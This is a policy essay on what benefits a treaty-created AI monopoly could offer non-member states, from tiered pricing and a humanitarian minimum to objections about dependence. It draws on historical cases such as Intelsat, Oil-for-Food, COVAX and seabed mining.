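Large price differences give people a reason to buy in the cheap market and sell in the expensive one. GlaxoSmithKline once sold three HIV drugs to five African countries at 10 to 20 per cent of European prices. McKerrow's *Profiteers undermine preferential pricing and make millions diverting cheap drugs* describes how importers diverted 28 shipments, for which the African buyers had paid about $3 million. The drugs would have sold for about $18 million in Europe, and they were back in Europe within three weeks of landing in Africa. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2016/793* (2016) is meant to keep such medicines out of the European market. The European Parliament's *Avoiding trade diversion into the EU of certain key medicines* (2016) reports that the European Commission treats this separation of markets as a necessary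 part of tiered pricing.

A company in a low-price state could resell AI access by passing foreign customers' requests to the regime's model through its own account and charging a little less than those customers would pay at home. Customs officers could not catch this, because nothing would be shipped. But the AI supplier would handle every request, whereas a drug company loses track of its pills once they leave the warehouse. The supplier could limit each state to the amount its own population might plausibly use, and close accounts whose traffic looked foreign.

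Such limits would protect more than revenue. Without them, a reseller could supply a state that had lost its good standing, which would weaken the threat meant to keep states in line. But limits on accounts would not prevent the resale of physical products. If the regime sold an AI-designed drug cheaply to poor countries, it would face the same resale problem as GlaxoSmithKline.

### One price for everyone: Intelsat

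A uniform price would remove the incentive to resell between markets. *Factors influencing global antiretroviral procurement prices* reports that Pfizer charged every country the same price for the HIV drug maraviroc. No country could complain that it was paying more than its neighbour, but poor countries had to pay as much as rich ones.

Intelsat also had to charge every applicant the same rate for the same type of use, under Article V of the *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1971). Article X required the Board of Governors to follow that rule when it set terms for telecommunications organisations from non-member countries. Outside users could also complain, through the Board, to the Meeting of Signatories, the assembly of Intelsat's investors. Forethought's draft contains neither an equal-price rule nor a complaints procedure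 for outside states.

Non-members used these rights. In *INTELSAT*, Wear (1995), then the organisation's general counsel, counted 136 signatories but more than 200 countries, territories and dependencies receiving service. A non-member government could name an organisation to use the satellites, but that organisation could not invest. Signatories usually earned at least 14 per cent on their capital. According to Forethought, the original 1964 agreements also gave members free access to inventions and technical data. Members and non-members paid the same for the service, so the advantages of membership were profits, votes and technical knowledge.

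The single price became a burden when competitors arrived. Wear complained that rival systems could offer discounts and charge more on busy routes, while Intelsat could do neither and still had to serve little-used routes to poor countries. As competition lowered prices in rich countries, the equal-price rule also lowered them in developing countries, where Forethought thinks they would otherwise have been much higher. Rich countries lost interest in supporting the system, and Intelsat became a private company in 2001.

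An equal-price rule in an AI regime would protect a country like Honduras from paying several times more than a richer neighbour. But developing countries got cheaper satellite service because Intelsat had competitors in rich countries, and a successful monopoly developer would have no competitors. A uniform price could also be too expensive for most people in poor countries, as the $20 ChatGPT subscription was.

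### Paying customers and restraint

Non-members of Intelsat paid the same rates as members for satellite service and made no other commitments. Members had to consult Intelsat before using separate satellites for international traffic, partly to avoid significant economic harm to the common system, under Article XIV of the Intelsat agreement (United Nations text).

If the regime sold access without requiring buyers to give up frontier training, a state could use the regime's models throughout its economy and spend the money it saved on its own frontier programme. The regime would collect revenue but be no closer to a monopoly.

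Profit-sharing without conditions has the same weakness. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* proposes spreading the gains from AI by encouraging wide international shareholding in the companies that build it, as a more inclusive and practical alternative to a project like Intelsat. A government that held shares could collect dividends while training frontier models itself. Any restraint on its training would have to come from additional international agreements, which the proposal leaves room for.

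Forethought avoids the problem by making good standing a condition of everything it offers. But most states would give up almost nothing to meet that condition, because few of the 160 states in the example could train a model above 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP. Much of the pool would go to states for doing what they would have done anyway. That spending is worthwhile if fairness is one of the aims, but it does little to prevent a race.

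The offer is least persuasive to the state whose restraint matters most. A rival of 1.4 billion people would receive about $6 billion a year from the pool for giving up a programme that it may regard as essential to its security. Access to trade would be worth far more to it. Joining and buying a large stake might be too, since 10 per cent of the equity would earn $50 billion a year in the example. The regime could instead pay each state according to the programme it gave up. This would direct money to states whose decisions it might change, but it would also give other states a reason to start programmes so that they could be paid to stop.

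## A humanitarian minimum for everyone, whatever their government decides

Under both members-only terms and paid access, what a sick person can get depends on what her government does. If it refuses to join, or trains a model above the limit, she may lose access to a medicine that the monopoly developer designed, even though she had no say in either decision. A humanitarian minimum would give people basic benefits whatever their government does, even in states the regime is trying to punish.

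Neither Forethought's draft treaty nor the members-only plans include a humanitarian minimum. The case for one comes from moral philosophy, human rights law and proposals to share AI with poor countries. Most of the evidence on whether it could work comes from sanctions and vaccines.

### Why people might have a claim of their own

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) argue in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* that everyone has a moral claim to benefit materially from transformative technologies such as AI, even people who did nothing to help build them.

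One of their arguments starts from basic rights to things like food, health care and education. When a technology is the only way to secure such a right, as a drug may be during an epidemic, the need for it can override the owner's right to exclusive control. The duty to help falls first on a person's own state. If that state cannot or will not act, the duty passes to whoever is best able to help, which would be the monopoly developer if no one else could make a needed medicine.

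Sharing knowledge can also save many lives at little cost. The Chamberlens, a family of barber-surgeons in London, developed obstetric forceps in the early 1600s and hid them from competitors for more than three generations. In 1723 the Flemish surgeon Jan Palfijn published a similar device of his own, and within a decade forceps were standard in medical practice. Volvo, by contrast, let every carmaker use its 1959 design for the three-point seat belt without paying royalties. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh cite estimates that the belt has saved 250,000 to 350,000 lives in the United States alone.

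The regime's investors could object that their costs are not small, since a single training run might cost $1 trillion. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that the cost should be judged relative to the gain, though they acknowledge that some philosophers disagree. An easier reply is that the poorest outside states could not have paid much anyway, so supplying them would cost the regime little beyond production and delivery. At $40 per person a year, the price of the generic HIV injection, supplying 10 million people would cost $400 million a year. If the project made $500 billion a year, that would be 0.08 per cent of its profit.

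The other argument that matters for outside states is about luck. A child born in sub-Saharan Africa is fifteen times more likely to die before the age of five than one born in a high-income country, and no child chooses where to be born. Few people choose their government's position on an AI treaty either. The argument is less convincing for a democracy whose voters wanted to stay out, but even there it applies to children and to voters who wanted to join.

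The argument from basic rights supports a minimum but not an equal share, because it no longer applies once people have what they need for a decent life. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh also concede that many ordinary uses of AI may not yet be necessary to secure anyone's rights, though they could become so.

### The right to benefit from science

Article 27 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights (1948) gives everyone a right to share in scientific advancement and its benefits. Article 15 of the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights (1966), a treaty that more than 170 states have ratified, includes a similar right.

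In General Comment 25 (2020), the United Nations committee that monitors the covenant explained that the benefits of science under Article 15 include products such as vaccines as well as scientific knowledge. It said that states should share these benefits internationally, particularly with developing countries and people in poverty, and above all when other rights such as health depend on them. It also listed AI among the new technologies that states should manage in line with human rights.

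According to General Comment 8 (1997), an earlier text on economic sanctions from the same committee, people do not forfeit their basic economic and social rights when their leaders break the rules of international peace and security.

An outside state would have little hope of enforcing Article 15 against the regime. General comments are influential interpretations but do not bind states. Lawyers disagree about how much a state owes to people outside its territory, and an international AI project would not itself be a party to the covenant. The United States, which would hold most of the votes in Forethought's project, signed the covenant in 1977 but has never ratified it. A humanitarian minimum would therefore have to be part of the regime's own treaty.

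Some researchers have already applied the right to share in scientific progress to AI. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* (2025) warns that concentrated computing power, investment and decision-making could undermine this right. It recommends patent pools, in which owners license their patents together, and public AI infrastructure that would offer models, data and APIs to poorer countries. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) makes a fuller proposal, which aims to redistribute economic gains, transfer technology and skills, and prevent the spread of dangerous capabilities.

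These proposals are meant for a world with many AI developers, and they cover poor countries regardless of which treaties those countries have signed. They also favour open-weight models, but a monopoly developer could not release the weights of its frontier models without losing control of them. The third aim does apply directly to a monopoly, because a minimum that helped a hostile government build its own frontier AI would defeat the regime's purpose.

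### Which benefits could feed a rival

The risk of diversion depends heavily on the type of benefit. A government can steal a shipment of antibiotics, but it cannot use them to train an AI model. The ratings below are judgements about typical cases.

| Benefit | Can the supplier withdraw it? | Could it feed a rival AI programme? | How much basic need does it meet? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished medicines | Future shipments only | Hardly, though they may save the government money | A great deal |
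| Scientific results | No | Hardly, if they are about malaria; directly, if they are about chips or AI training | A great deal, where somebody can turn them into products |
| Narrow tools, such as software for reading scans or forecasting floods | Yes, if they run on the supplier's computers | Very little | A fair amount, where there are clinics and phones |
| Supervised model access | Yes, but users keep what they have learned | Somewhat, through help with programming and research | A fair amount, but little for people who are offline |
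| Model weights | No | Yes, because engineers can study and retrain the model | Little more than supervised access, except where connections are poor |
| Chips | No, unless they have a remote off switch | Yes, in large numbers | Little directly |
| Cash | Future payments only | Yes, if somebody will sell the state chips or expertise | A great deal, if it reaches poor people |

Cash is the hardest to judge. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh prefer technology to aid money, which often comes with conditions and distortions. Cash does let people buy what they need most, but a government can take it and spend it on something else.

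Medicines have a milder form of the same weakness. Suppose the regime supplies $10 worth of medicine per person to a country of 50 million, at a cost of $500 million a year. If the government would have bought all of it anyway, it could spend a year's savings on about 16,000 H100 chips at 2025 prices. Running at 40 per cent of their peak speed of about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second each, the chips would take five years to reach Forethought's limit of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, but less than two days to reach MAGIC's original limit of 10<sup>24</sup>.

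The money a state saves on medicine could matter if the state could buy chips with it, but export controls are a better way to prevent that than withholding medicine. The calculation also overstates the savings, since a poor government would not have bought most of these medicines. The regime could reduce the savings further by supplying products that the country does not already buy.

Supervised model access is the borderline case for the humanitarian minimum. The supplier can cut it off, but a general-purpose model that helps a nurse can also help an engineer design a training run, and a hostile government could use it to monitor dissidents. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh want to restrict uses of AI that threaten human rights, such as surveillance by authoritarian states, and that restriction would apply to the minimum too.

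### What the minimum could contain

A benefit is suitable if it meets a basic need and a government cannot easily turn it into a frontier AI programme. Finished medicines, vaccines and diagnostic tests clearly qualify. So do scientific results about health, farming and natural disasters, once someone has checked that they would not help to make a weapon. Narrow AI tools qualify if they run on the supplier's computers. The supplier could also give away copies of small ones, because a program that reads chest X-rays, for example, is of almost no use for building general AI.

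The minimum could also include supervised access to a frontier model for particular users, such as hospitals, aid agencies and emergency services. General access for everybody in an outside state would be hard to police, and it is one of the main things Forethought would offer in return for good standing. Frontier weights, large numbers of chips and cash for governments fail the test, but aid agencies could still give small amounts of cash directly to people in need.

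Software and recipes are of little use without clinics, electricity and phones. Dennis and colleagues recommend immediate funding for basic digital infrastructure and for AI applications that serve development goals, because both are promising and low-risk. A regime could include phone networks in the minimum for the same reason, as long as it did not also pay for data centres.

The regime would also need a rule about withdrawal. If it can cut off the minimum whenever it disapproves of a government, the minimum becomes a form of leverage. Patients on HIV treatment need a steady supply of medicine, and stopping it to punish a breach of the training limit would harm them far more than it would harm the officials responsible. The regime could withdraw a benefit only when that benefit itself is misused. For example, it could close a hospital's account if somebody used it to write training code,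 but continue the medicine deliveries.

### Food and medicine for Iraq

The United Nations Oil-for-Food Programme was the largest attempt to supply a population while punishing its government. The Security Council imposed sanctions on Iraq in August 1990, after the invasion of Kuwait. The sanctions exempted medicine from the start, as well as food in humanitarian circumstances, but Iraq could no longer legally sell oil to pay for them.

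In 1991 the Council offered to let Iraq sell $1.6 billion of oil under UN supervision to buy supplies. The government refused, calling the conditions an attack on its sovereignty. The Council made a better offer in Resolution 986 in April 1995. Iraq accepted in May 1996, and the first food arrived in March 1997, more than six years after the sanctions began.

Once the programme was running, the monthly ration rose from about 1,200 kilocalories per person per day in 1996 to about 2,200 by 2002, when some 60 per cent of Iraqis depended on it. The independent inquiry led by Paul Volcker, a former chairman of the US Federal Reserve, found that the programme had provided minimal standards of nutrition and health care for millions of people.

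In 2005 the same inquiry documented extensive corruption. Iraq sold $64.2 billion of oil through the programme and bought $34.5 billion of humanitarian goods. The government collected about $1.8 billion in illegal payments, mostly kickbacks from suppliers, and more than 2,200 companies had contracts that involved kickbacks. The government could collect these payments because the UN let it choose its own buyers and suppliers. The $1.8 billion was less than 3 per cent of the oil revenue, and smuggling outside the programme earned the government several times as much.

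Fear of diversion also delayed legitimate supplies. Any member of the Council's sanctions committee could put a contract on hold if the goods might have a military use, and by 2002 contracts worth about $5 billion were waiting, including some for water treatment and electricity. In May 2002 the Council published a list of sensitive goods and let everything else through without the committee's approval. An AI regime could use such a list from the start, since most medicines and crop varieties would never appear on it.

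Iraq's government also controlled much of the evidence about need. A 1999 survey found that deaths of young children had more than doubled in government-controlled areas. Later surveys did not find that increase, and researchers have since concluded that the government manipulated the data. An AI regime would need its own information about who lacked basic necessities.

### Exemptions written in advance

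For years, aid agencies working under sanctions often had to ask permission case by case. Resolution 2664, which the Security Council adopted on 9 December 2022 with 14 votes in favour and India abstaining, replaced this with a standing exemption from UN asset freezes. The exemption allows the funds, goods and services needed for humanitarian aid or other support for basic human needs. It covers UN agencies, the Red Cross and Red Crescent, many non-governmental organisations, and the partners who carry out their work.

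The Council first limited the exemption to two years for the sanctions on al-Qaeda and Islamic State, where fear of diversion was greatest, then made it permanent in December 2024. Providers must make reasonable efforts to keep sanctioned people from benefiting, but they do not have to prove that no aid will ever be diverted.

Resolution 2664 covers only asset freezes, so UN bans on particular goods still apply. Aid agencies in North Korea, for example, need permission to import some machinery and metal goods. An AI regime that copied the resolution would therefore not help a hospital whose new scanner contained a controlled chip. The regime would need a second exemption for finished medical equipment.

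Resolution 2664 does not cover sanctions that governments impose on their own, although the United States issued matching licences within two weeks. It also provides no funding. It removes a legal obstacle for agencies that already have supplies, but the monopoly developer would be the only source of some supplies.

### COVAX and the problem of going last

COVAX, which the World Health Organization (WHO) and its partners set up in 2020, was meant to buy COVID-19 vaccines for the whole world and share them fairly. It aimed to deliver two billion doses by the end of 2021 but reached its first billion only in January 2022. By the time it closed at the end of 2023, it had delivered nearly two billion doses to 146 countries and territories.

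COVAX was short of supply as well as money. By March 2021 rich countries, with about 16 per cent of the world's population, had ordered around 70 per cent of that year's vaccine supply. COVAX was also relying heavily on one Indian manufacturer, and India restricted exports that month when its own epidemic worsened. If a humanitarian minimum came from whatever was left after members had bought what they wanted, it would probably arrive late too. Its supply would also be even more concentrated than COVAX's, because it would all come from one developer.

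COVAX did better at ignoring political status. Taiwan is not a member of the WHO, but it received nearly 200,000 doses in April 2021. COVAX had more difficulty supplying people whom no government programme would reach, including refugees and people in areas under the control of armed groups. It set aside up to 5 per cent of its doses for them, but the first delivery from this reserve, 1.6 million doses for displaced Afghans in Iran, did not arrive until November 2021. Several manufacturers wanted whoever gave the injections to accept legal liability for side effects, which aid agencies could not afford to do.

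Some governments also refuse help. In September 2021 North Korea turned down almost three million Covid-19 vaccine doses and suggested sending them to countries with worse outbreaks. The monopoly can promise to supply people whatever their government decides, but it cannot vaccinate them without access to the country. Information is easier to deliver against a government's wishes, because people can pass on a published treatment guide by phone.

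### The pandemic agreement

Countries tried to fix COVAX's weakness with the WHO Pandemic Agreement, which they adopted on 20 May 2025. Under Article 12, participating manufacturers would sign binding contracts to give the WHO rapid access to a target of 20 per cent of the vaccines, drugs and tests they made during a pandemic emergency ("The World and Japan" Database, 2025). The WHO would get these as they were produced, without waiting for richer buyers to finish. At least 10 per cent of production would be donated, and the rest of the 20 per cent would be available at affordable prices. If a company made a billion doses, the WHO would receive at least 100 million free and could buy up to another 100 million.

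The WHO would distribute these products according to public health risk and need. Article 12 does not limit them to countries that have joined the agreement, and Article 13 brings WHO members outside the agreement into discussions about the supply network. These terms come close to a humanitarian minimum in a treaty. But they cover only manufacturers that choose to take part, and the 20 per cent target applies only in a declared pandemic emergency.

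None of this is in force. Countries cannot sign the agreement until they have adopted an annex on pathogen access and benefit sharing, which will contain the details, according to PAHO, the WHO's regional office for the Americas. The agreement then needs 60 ratifications to take effect, according to CIDRAP's *World Health Assembly adopts Pandemic Agreement, ups funding for WHO*. Negotiators missed their May 2026 deadline. *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) attributes this to substantial differences between many developing countries, mainly the Africa Group and the Group for Equity, and several industrialised ones, including European Union members.

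In September, WHO member states were still negotiating which pathogens the system should cover, although delegates saw their positions converging (Ramakrishnan, 2026, *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*). After another round in November, WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gave May 2027 as the new target.

The central dispute has been whether benefits should depend on a country's contribution. Under the annex, countries would share samples and genetic data from dangerous pathogens, and manufacturers that used them would share the resulting products. *The Pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing System* (Berman and Sharma, 2024) describes how the pharmaceutical industry wanted to separate access from benefits. Under its proposal, companies would get free access to pathogens and in return accept mandatory commitments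 to supply poorer countries. Developing countries insisted on keeping the link because their experience with COVID-19 had made them want legally binding obligations.

A humanitarian minimum is unconditional, so it resembles the industry's position more than that of the countries it is supposed to help. Those countries' worry would apply to an AI regime too. Most outside states have nothing the monopoly developer needs, so they would have little to bargain with if members later cut the minimum. Binding contracts would help, especially if they set aside a share of production in advance and an independent body such as the WHO held the stocks.

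### Would states still have a reason to join?

A humanitarian minimum, like any free access, can be criticized for rewarding states that stay out. *Sharing the AI Windfall* proposes that the United States use financial benefits and monitored access to private frontier models to persuade states to join a coalition on safe AI development. On that view, a generous minimum weakens the regime's best peaceful way to bring states in, and everyone's safety, including that of people in outside states, depends on bringing them in.

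But the minimum need not include what governments want most. The list above leaves out money for governments, general access to frontier models, chips, profits, votes and any promise about sovereignty. A wide gap between members and outside states would therefore remain.

Withholding medicine is also a poor way to pressure governments. It puts pressure only on those that care about their sick citizens, and they are more likely to be open to negotiation anyway. Iraq's rulers turned down the UN's first offer and waited almost five years to accept another, while the population went short of food. This is only one case, but it suggests that hardship does not quickly change a government's position when the government can shift the hardship onto its people.

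This reply works less well for MAGIC, whose first inducement is largely medical, and it may weaken over time in any regime. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh note that what people can claim as a basic right depends partly on the technology of their time, so a minimum based on rights would grow as AI improved. If AI eventually produced a cure for most cancers, the minimum might include one of the most valuable things the regime could offer.

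A regime could limit the growth of the minimum by keeping a list, as the WHO does with its list of essential medicines, which it revises every two years. It could also give members new products first and add them to the minimum after a fixed period. A three-year delay might be tolerable for a better crop variety. But if the product were a cure for a common fatal disease, people in outside states would die during the delay, and the regime would have to decide how many deaths it would accept to give those states an extra reason to join.

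## The case against letting a monopoly set the terms

Member states would choose the goods in a humanitarian minimum and set the conditions for paid access. Some critics see this as the real problem, because asking which benefits outside states should receive already assumes that those states will be recipients and that other governments will decide what they get.

Few of these critics have written about a monopoly created by treaty. Most worry about the lead that a few companies in the United States and China already have. But a treaty monopoly would protect such a lead by law, so their arguments apply to it at least as strongly.

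### Dependence on somebody else's AI

Dennis and colleagues define technological self-determination as a nation's capacity to develop, adopt and regulate technology in line with its people's values and needs, without undue outside control. A state can have excellent access to AI and still have very little of this capacity. If its hospitals, schools and tax office all ran on the monopoly's models, its government could not retrain those models for a local language, check how they produce answers, or choose which requests they refuse.

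Dennis and colleagues cite, among others, Abeba Birhane, an Ethiopian-born cognitive scientist, on this kind of dependency. In a 2020 essay, she compared the spread of Western AI in Africa to colonialism, with companies in the place of governments. She argued that the imported systems are poorly suited to African problems, hold back local products and leave the continent reliant on foreign software. A humanitarian minimum could hold back local products too, because a local company could hardly compete with a free program for reading chest X-rays.

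In *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025) also object to the term "benefit-sharing". They argue that "sharing" may reproduce dependency and that "benefits" hides the extractive roots of the profits. They see the same pattern in global health, where poorer countries supply genetic resources for research but usually do not get the resulting products.

Most countries already import their aircraft, medicines and computer chips, and few people think this ends their independence. AI could be different because a whole economy might run on it. A monopoly would also leave only one seller, whereas today a country that dislikes an American model may be able to use a Chinese one.

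### When access can be withdrawn

Dennis and colleagues warn that a state which plans around shared benefits and then loses them could be more vulnerable than if it had never received them. The June 2026 suspension of foreign access to American models made this more than a theoretical worry.

Suppose the regime's models add 10 per cent to a country's income each year. If the regime cut the country off, it would lose 20 per cent that year, because it would have scrapped its old systems and its staff would have forgotten how to work without AI. A weaker system of its own would reliably add 4 per cent. If the chance of being cut off in a given year is *q*, the expected gain from access, in per cent, is 10(1 − *q*) − 20*q*, or 10 − 30*q*. That is more than the country would gain from its own system only if *q* is below 20 per cent.

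A discount worth 1 per cent of national income would raise this threshold only to about 23 per cent, while halving the damage from a cut-off would raise it to 30 per cent. In this example, a long notice period or a local copy of an older model to fall back on would do more than a lower price to make access attractive, but Forethought's draft provides neither.

### Opposing any monopoly, or wanting a say in one

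Some of these objections apply to every monopoly, however it is governed. One vote among 150 would not let a country adapt a model to its own needs, and Birhane's complaint about imports that fit poorly would still hold if African governments had helped to approve them. Other objections are about exclusion from decisions, and a regime could address those by sharing power.

Wiaterek and Snoeij take a middle position. They want poorer states to bargain on their own terms, and suggest that India could lead because it is OpenAI's second-largest market. But they think India might demand the means to develop frontier systems locally as well as access to them. A monopoly could grant access, but it could allow local frontier training only as an exception, as Forethought would for approved members.

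Some people would accept a monopoly if they helped to govern it. Forethought's plan would not satisfy them, because it bases votes on investment. MIRI's earlier treaty draft, which gives each member one vote, is closer to what they want, but it is a plan for a halt.

### A joint project by middle powers

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry et al., 2025) proposes that countries outside the two leading AI powers build frontier models together. The paper uses the term "bridge powers" for countries with substantial talent and computing but not enough to stay at the frontier alone. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published it, and its 29 contributors include the Canadian AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and K. VijayRaghavan, a former principal scientific adviser to the Indian government.

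Such countries, they argue, will fall behind economically and militarily if they refuse American or Chinese systems, but if they adopt one, its supplier can copy their data, degrade their service or cut it off. A partnership would spread the fixed cost of training among its members and guarantee each of them access.

They estimate that the largest training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028, up from about $0.5 billion in 2025, and that the computing cluster for it will cost about $21 billion. Several countries could afford that together. But the estimate may be much too low. They projected $1.15 billion for 2026, but acknowledge that Anthropic's chief executive expected $5 billion to $10 billion. Forethought's projection is far higher, at $1 trillion.

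The partners would also start far behind. In October 2025 the United States had computing power equal to about 1,079,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and the other G7 countries had 79,000 between them. Planned European data centres would add more than 500,000 specialised chips by 2027. The plan's case on talent is that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. That count includes people who moved to American companies years ago and might not return.

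The project would also still depend on chips that American companies sell, so an AI monopoly that controlled chip exports could stop it. It makes more sense to start the project before a monopoly exists. Canada, Germany and Japan, which Forethought wants as founders of its own project, could use a working joint programme to demand more than the small stakes on offer. Abecassis and colleagues expect the programme to help their countries in future negotiations over AI.

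The partnership would also leave some states outside. Its members would get cheap, guaranteed access, which Abecassis and colleagues present as an advantage over both the superpowers and non-participating countries. They argue that withholding the technology from everyone else would be harder for partners with differing interests, who would have to agree to do it, than for a single state. Still, a poor country with no data centres would again be choosing among terms that other governments wrote.

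### Reliance on open models

A cheaper way to avoid losing access is to use models whose weights anyone can download. A government can run such a model on its own computers, adapt it, and keep it whatever the developer later decides. Abecassis and colleagues accept that this may be enough for many commercial purposes, and report that in 2025 some open models were only about three months behind the best closed ones in certain abilities.

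Opponents of letting a monopoly set the terms do not think a state can rely on open models for long. Some licences restrict use. Meta's Llama licence, for example, prohibits most military applications. Governments may also stop companies from releasing weights once the models could help people make weapons. A country that uses open models therefore still depends on others being willing to release new ones.

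A monopoly would make this worse, because the only legal frontier developer would not publish its weights. Outside states could keep improving their existing models and training smaller ones. These might serve them well for some years, but the gap between them and the regime's models would probably grow.

### A power to stop the project

A multi-sovereign system would keep frontier AI in one international project but give every participating state some power to halt it. Most advanced chips would sit in a few closely monitored data centres, under an international body that could restrict access for states that broke the rules. As a safeguard against the body itself, a minority of members, perhaps 30 per cent, could together trigger remote off switches. In an extreme case, a single state could attack a data centre, so the sites would be far from cities.

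This design gives smaller members much more than Forethought's does, since Forethought's would share the kill switches only among the founders. Because the threshold is low, no single government could take over the project and continue it over other members' objections. Members could also force a pause that the body opposed, and a quota could gradually distribute computing power according to population and need.

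The protection is uneven, though. Only a few states have missiles that could destroy a distant data centre. A 30 per cent minority could threaten a shutdown to win concessions unrelated to safety. An off switch does not help a state that has lost its access, because using it would cut off everyone else without restoring that state's access. States that had not joined would have no switch. The United States would also have to accept a minority's right to stop the project, and it might well refuse.

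### One unsafe project anywhere

Supporters of a monopoly reply that no country should decide on frontier AI alone, because an accident would also harm other countries. The strongest version of this reply is the title of the book behind MIRI's earlier treaty draft, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. On this view, self-determination gives a country no more right to train frontier AI than to release smallpox.

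If five frontier projects each had an independent 2 per cent chance of causing a global catastrophe, the chance that at least one would do so would be almost 10 per cent. Competition could also raise each project's risk. Abecassis and colleagues want their partnership to attract researchers by being more responsible than its rivals, but they also urge governments to move quickly because the chance to catch up is disappearing.

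The reply is a good argument against extra developers, and so counts heavily against the joint project, but it applies to open models only when their developers train above the limit. It also doesn't settle who should control the remaining project. In the example, a lone project would lose its safety advantage if it were about five times as dangerous as each of the five, which might happen if nobody outside could check it. States that accept the limit can therefore still insist on inspections, votes or an off switch, and the argument about risk gives them a reason to.

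### Mining the international seabed

Deep-sea mining is a current example of a state contesting an exclusive regime from outside. The International Seabed Authority (ISA), created by the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, claims sole authority over mining on the seabed beyond national waters, an area covering 54 per cent of the ocean floor. The convention calls the minerals there the common heritage of humankind and requires states to share the proceeds fairly. The United States is not among the 172 parties to the convention that Carvalho (2026) counted in June in *Information Reported by the Secretary-General of the International Seabed Authority*.

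A largely dormant 1980 law lets American companies apply to their own government to mine the same seabed. In March 2025 the US subsidiary of The Metals Company (TMC), a Canadian firm, announced it would do so. On 24 April President Trump signed an executive order to speed up such permits. The subsidiary applied that month for two exploration licences and a permit for commercial mining between Hawaii and Mexico, according to Inside Climate News' *Nations Denounce Deep Sea Mining Company's Bid to Exploit Metals*.

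In March, Carvalho, the head of the International Seabed Authority, warned that unilateral mining would violate international law. The Authority's *SG Statement on the US Executive Order* (2025) later objected that the order reached into areas beyond national jurisdiction. Fieseler reports in *Trump's push to mine deep-sea battery metals draws ire from allies* that American allies also condemned the plan at talks in Jamaica, and that some of them sided with China.

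ISA members found it harder to agree on a response. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026) describes how they reaffirmed the ISA's exclusive authority but could not agree to ask an international tribunal for an advisory opinion on mining outside the convention. Russia supported the request and China supported it in principle, but many others, including the African Group, Canada and Norway, wanted more consultation first. The members will return to the question in 2027. Forty-six countries also wanted a moratorium on all deep-sea mining, and Greenpeace International's *Deep sea mining moratorium support surges to 46 countries* (2026) contrasts their support with the ISA's failure to act against the United States.

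TMC was working under both systems, since another of its subsidiaries holds an ISA exploration contract for some of the seabed in the American application. In July the ISA's Council extended that contract because the subsidiary had met the criteria for renewal, according to Mongabay's *UN regulator delays deep sea mining rules but extends criticized exploration contract* (2026). Greenpeace told delegates that the American application drew on data from exploration under ISA contracts. When the ISA asked its contractors whether they were complying with the convention, two TMC subsidiaries took the ISA to the tribunal. The tribunal ordered the ISA to explain its procedure to them, but this does not prejudge the case, according to the International Seabed Authority's *Statement on the orders delivered by the Seabed Disputes Chamber* (2026).

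An AI company with offices in both member and outside states could do something similar, learning inside the regime and training outside it.

The United States told the July meeting that it had not approved any application, but it has since moved closer to approving one. Its ocean agency certified TMC's exploration application, the first such certification under Trump, and two conservation groups sued on 30 September (Center for Biological Diversity, *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit*, 2026). In November, TMC expected a decision on its licence and mining permit by mid-December (Marine Technology News, *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month*, 2026). The separate exploration leases that the United States awarded in November cover its own federal waters (Tomassoni, *Trump Administration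 Awards First-Ever Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Leases*, 2026), where the ISA has no authority.

The United States, the world's most powerful state, is challenging the exclusive regime, while many poorer countries are defending it because it gives them votes, a claim on the proceeds and areas reserved for joint development. Some ISA members complained that the American applications overlap with those areas. The poorer countries' support suggests that many states would accept an international monopoly that they helped to govern. It is weaker evidence about whether they would accept a regime like Forethought's, in which they would have almost no say.

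The comparison is also imperfect because the ISA licenses others to mine but does not mine anything itself, and its own mining arm has a budget of only $794,500 for 2027 and 2028. An AI regime would both make the product and forbid competitors. It would also regulate data centres inside other countries, whereas no state owns the international seabed. An outside state would therefore have a stronger legal objection to an AI monopoly than the United States has to the ISA.

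The consequences of defiance differ too. Mining ships are slow and easy to see, and a single unauthorised mine would damage the sea floor and the ISA's standing but would not endanger the rest of the world. ISA members can safely spend another year on the wording of a legal question, whereas the members of an AI regime might have only months to act if a rival had started frontier training.

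## Do better terms for members persuade states to join?

The United States has stayed out of the seabed convention partly because opponents in the Senate think the country would give up more than it gained by joining. A government invited into an AI monopoly would make a similar calculation, but besides joining or staying out quietly, it could race to develop AI itself.

### Joining, staying out or racing

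A small model shows how the three choices interact. Its numbers are only an illustration.

Suppose membership in the regime gives any state benefits worth 10 and burdens of 4. An outside state in good standing receives access worth *a* and bears a burden of 1 from letting inspectors confirm that it does no frontier training. A state that races gets nothing from the regime but has its own programme, worth 3 to a hesitant state with few chips and engineers and 7 to a rival.

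| Choice | Worth to a hesitant state | Worth to a rival |
|---|---|---|
| Join | 10 − 4 = 6 | 10 − 4 = 6 |
| Stay out in good standing | *a* − 1 | *a* − 1 |
| Race | 3 | 7 |

If outside states receive nothing, *a* is 0. The hesitant state joins, because 6 is more than 3, but the rival races, because 7 is more than 6.

The regime could try to restrain the rival by offering outside states better access. The rival prefers good standing to racing only when *a* is above 8. But the hesitant state would get 6 from joining, so it prefers to stay out in good standing once *a* is above 7. The regime does worst when *a* is between 7 and 8, because it has lost the hesitant state and the rival is still racing. Above 8, the rival stops racing, but no state joins.

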